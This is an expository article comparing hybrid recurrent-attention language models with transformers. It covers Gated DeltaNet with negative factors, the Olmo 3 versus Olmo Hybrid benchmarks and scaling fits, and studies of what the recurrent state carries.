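The hybrid's recurrence is Gated DeltaNet. Negative factors let it reflect its state, and without them the hybrid lost almost all of its advantage on the two tasks with updates. For each model, the researchers chose the run that was most accurate on the longest programs, so the scores don't measure how often training succeeds.

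### Attaching a tracker or a memory

The state tracker can also run outside the main stack, as in *Rational Transductors*, where Mohri runs a small linear recurrence beside a transformer and feeds its states to every layer. The recurrence's matrices depend only on the tokens, so one scan computes the states for the whole text. Some of the matrices preserve the state vector's norm, which suits modular counting. Others have non-negative columns that each sum to 1, so they can merge several states into one, as a reset requires.

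Mohri gives the parallel depth as about $L + \log T$ for $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, compared with $L \log T$ for a stack with a scan in every layer. For 32 layers and 65,536 tokens, the depths are 48 and 512. However, this counts an attention layer as one step. If each attention layer takes about $\log T$ rounds, both designs need roughly 500. The separate tracker also can't use what the transformer's layers have computed, and Mohri finds that interleaved recurrences have more expressive power per parameter. The experiments cover tasks such as modular counting and long-integer addition, so they don't show whether the design would improve a language model.

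Neural Turing machines (2014) are recurrent networks with an external memory and heads that move along it. Each move depends on what the network has just read from the memory, so the network has to run step by step. In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (Faria and Candido Junior, 2026), how the heads move and what they write depend only on the current input. A head's position is then a running total of its moves, which a scan can compute, and a second scan finds the contents of each memory cell. This version ran 3.6 to 18.5 times faster than the original.

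The simplified machine has no internal state to determine its next move, so it uses a chain of thought for value-dependent steps. Faria and Candido Junior trained it on six tasks, including parity and binary addition, with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested it on inputs of 41 to 120. The best of ten runs solved every task perfectly, as did the best run of the original machine. The best transformers scored between 0.21 and 0.65. Only 55% of the simplified machine's runs were perfect, compared with 35% of the original's.

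### Olmo 3 against Olmo Hybrid

The closest comparison at scale is between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two language models with about seven billion parameters each. Olmo 3 is a transformer in which three out of four layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers with negative factors. A direct replacement would have had 7.7 billion parameters and trained about 4% more slowly than Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues therefore removed two of the 32 heads in each layer, which reduced the model to 7.0 billion parameters, against 6.8 billion for Olmo 3. In a rough test, the smaller hybrid trained about 2.5% faster than the transformer.

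Both models trained on about six trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and matched the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 49% fewer. The hybrid's advantage on other benchmarks was less consistent.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after pretraining | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code, after pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
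| Mathematics, after further training on selected data | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code, after further training on selected data | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Retrieval and similar tasks in texts of 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |
| MMLU, after training on written reasoning | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), after training on written reasoning | 69.6 | 66.2 |

The hybrid was behind on code at first and later led by less than a point, whereas clear gains would be expected if state tracking were the main benefit. Its weaker results on competition mathematics may be due to its training on reasoning data made for Olmo 3. Its gain on long texts may be partly due to the baseline, whose windowed layers attend at most 4,096 tokens back.

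The hybrid also ran into the rounding problem that theorems about linear recurrences leave out. Its scores after this later training dropped sharply unless the researchers turned off a standard compiler optimisation. They suspect that small numerical differences add up over many state updates. Storing the state in 32-bit numbers largely restored the scores. In one test with 4,000-token outputs, the hybrid generated 3,077 tokens per second with the optimisation on and 1,565 with it off, compared with 2,164 for the transformer.

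The two models also differ in more than architecture. Olmo Hybrid trained on a newer mixture of data and with a different learning-rate schedule. Merrill and colleagues therefore ran a controlled study with identical data, using models of 60 million to one billion parameters. They fitted the loss of each architecture with

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For a model with seven billion parameters, the fit projects that a hybrid needs 1.68 times fewer tokens than a transformer. The 95% interval runs from 0.91 to 3.47, so it includes no saving at all.

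A second fit with both exponents fixed at 0.22 gives a clearer difference in $B$, which is 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, but the hybrid's $E$ is slightly higher, at 1.58 against 1.55. At seven billion parameters and six trillion tokens, both formulas predict a loss of about 2.15. The full-size hybrid reached 2.14 and the full-size transformer 2.17, so the hybrid did better in that pair, but the small runs do not establish how its advantage grows with scale.

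### Expressive power or something else

Merrill and colleagues propose a link between expressive power and loss. They assume that predicting text consists of many separate tasks, and that a model learns each one after seeing enough examples. A model whose architecture cannot express a task has to approximate it with a large lookup table, which takes more examples to learn. An architecture that can express more tasks would then need less data to reach the same loss. This explains the results only if ordinary text contains enough tasks that transformers cannot express.

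The most direct check is to remove the negative factors, as in the table of synthetic programs. Merrill and colleagues did this with one-billion-parameter models and measured the average bits per byte needed to predict benchmark answers (lower is better).

| Model with one billion parameters | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, negative factors allowed | 0.669 |
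| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, no negative factors | 0.667 |

The ability to reflect the state was decisive on the synthetic programs but made no difference here. Both Gated DeltaNet versions beat Mamba-2, so the benefit probably comes from something they share, such as the way DeltaNet replaces the old value stored under a key. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the result may contradict their explanation. They also note that nobody has ruled out that Gated DeltaNet without negative factors can solve some NC1-complete problems.

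Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Complex KDA*. They modified Kimi Delta Attention, the layer in Kimi Linear, a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, three billion of them active for any token. The original layer gives each entry of the state its own decay factor. They allowed those factors to be negative and let the layer reflect its state, so that a single update can rotate the state, which takes DeltaProduct two reflections. One modified layer can track five objects when each input may be any of their 60 even rearrangements, whereas the known constructions for Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 take four layers. The modified layer ran at 96 to 97% of the original's speed and extrapolated best to longer inputs when tracking the order of three or four objects. But in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, it predicted text about as well as the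 original.

Developers of large models have not treated this extra power as essential. Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear leave out negative factors. In ParaRNN, linear Mamba-2 did better than the nonlinear models, which also suggests that more expressive updates help little with ordinary text at these sizes.

Hybrids have practical advantages that don't depend on state tracking. Their recurrent layers need far less memory during generation than attention layers do, and Olmo Hybrid had fewer sudden jumps in its gradients than Olmo 3, which may make training more stable. The effect of hybrids on speed depends on text length. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), linear layers become faster than ordinary attention at about 8,000 tokens. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) found that, among models with 350 million parameters,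 hybrids generally had lower loss than purely recurrent stacks but trained more slowly.

Attention remains necessary for recall. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent seven-billion-parameter model trained on about six trillion tokens, scored 23.8 on the long-text tasks at 16,000 tokens, while Olmo Hybrid scored 90.0.

The results so far suggest that hybrids gain from a better mix of memory and training behaviour. They are good evidence that adding recurrence can improve a language model with little loss of speed, but weak evidence that the improvement comes from tracking long series of changes.

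### Which words improve

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on the same tokens. The hybrid's advantage was largest on content words such as nouns and verbs, where it gave the correct token about 4% more probability on average, compared with about 2.4% for function words such as "the" and "of". The advantage was smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones, and it almost vanished when the text repeated a long phrase, which a transformer can copy.

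In one of Li and Merrill's tests, models read a text that linked two entities to different attributes and, 32 to 1,024 tokens later, had to identify which entity had a given attribute. The hybrid stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at intermediate ones. Li and Merrill suggest that the recurrent layers track people and objects as a document develops. But the attributes never changed, so the test measures whether a model remembers a link, not whether it can update one.

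Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what the recurrent state carries in two released hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let each model read a context, deleted either the attention memory or the recurrent state, and then asked it a question. Without the attention memory, the models could not retrieve any item from a small dictionary. Without the recurrent state, they could name the language they had been told to answer in but almost never used it.

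The researchers then combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the first context and was in the language requested by the second. The recurrent state acted in these tests as a summary that determined how the model expressed its answer. The tests included no task with a series of updates, so they don't show whether the state can also track changes.

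Testing the large models on code execution would distinguish the explanations better than total loss does. The synthetic programs contain only assignments and swaps, which a linear recurrence can apply without knowing the current values. A program with the line "if x == 10: x = 0" inside a loop would require updates that depend on the current value, and the size of the numbers and the length of the loop could vary separately. Testing models that differ only in their recurrent layers on such programs would show whether the limits on counting matter for models trained on ordinary text.
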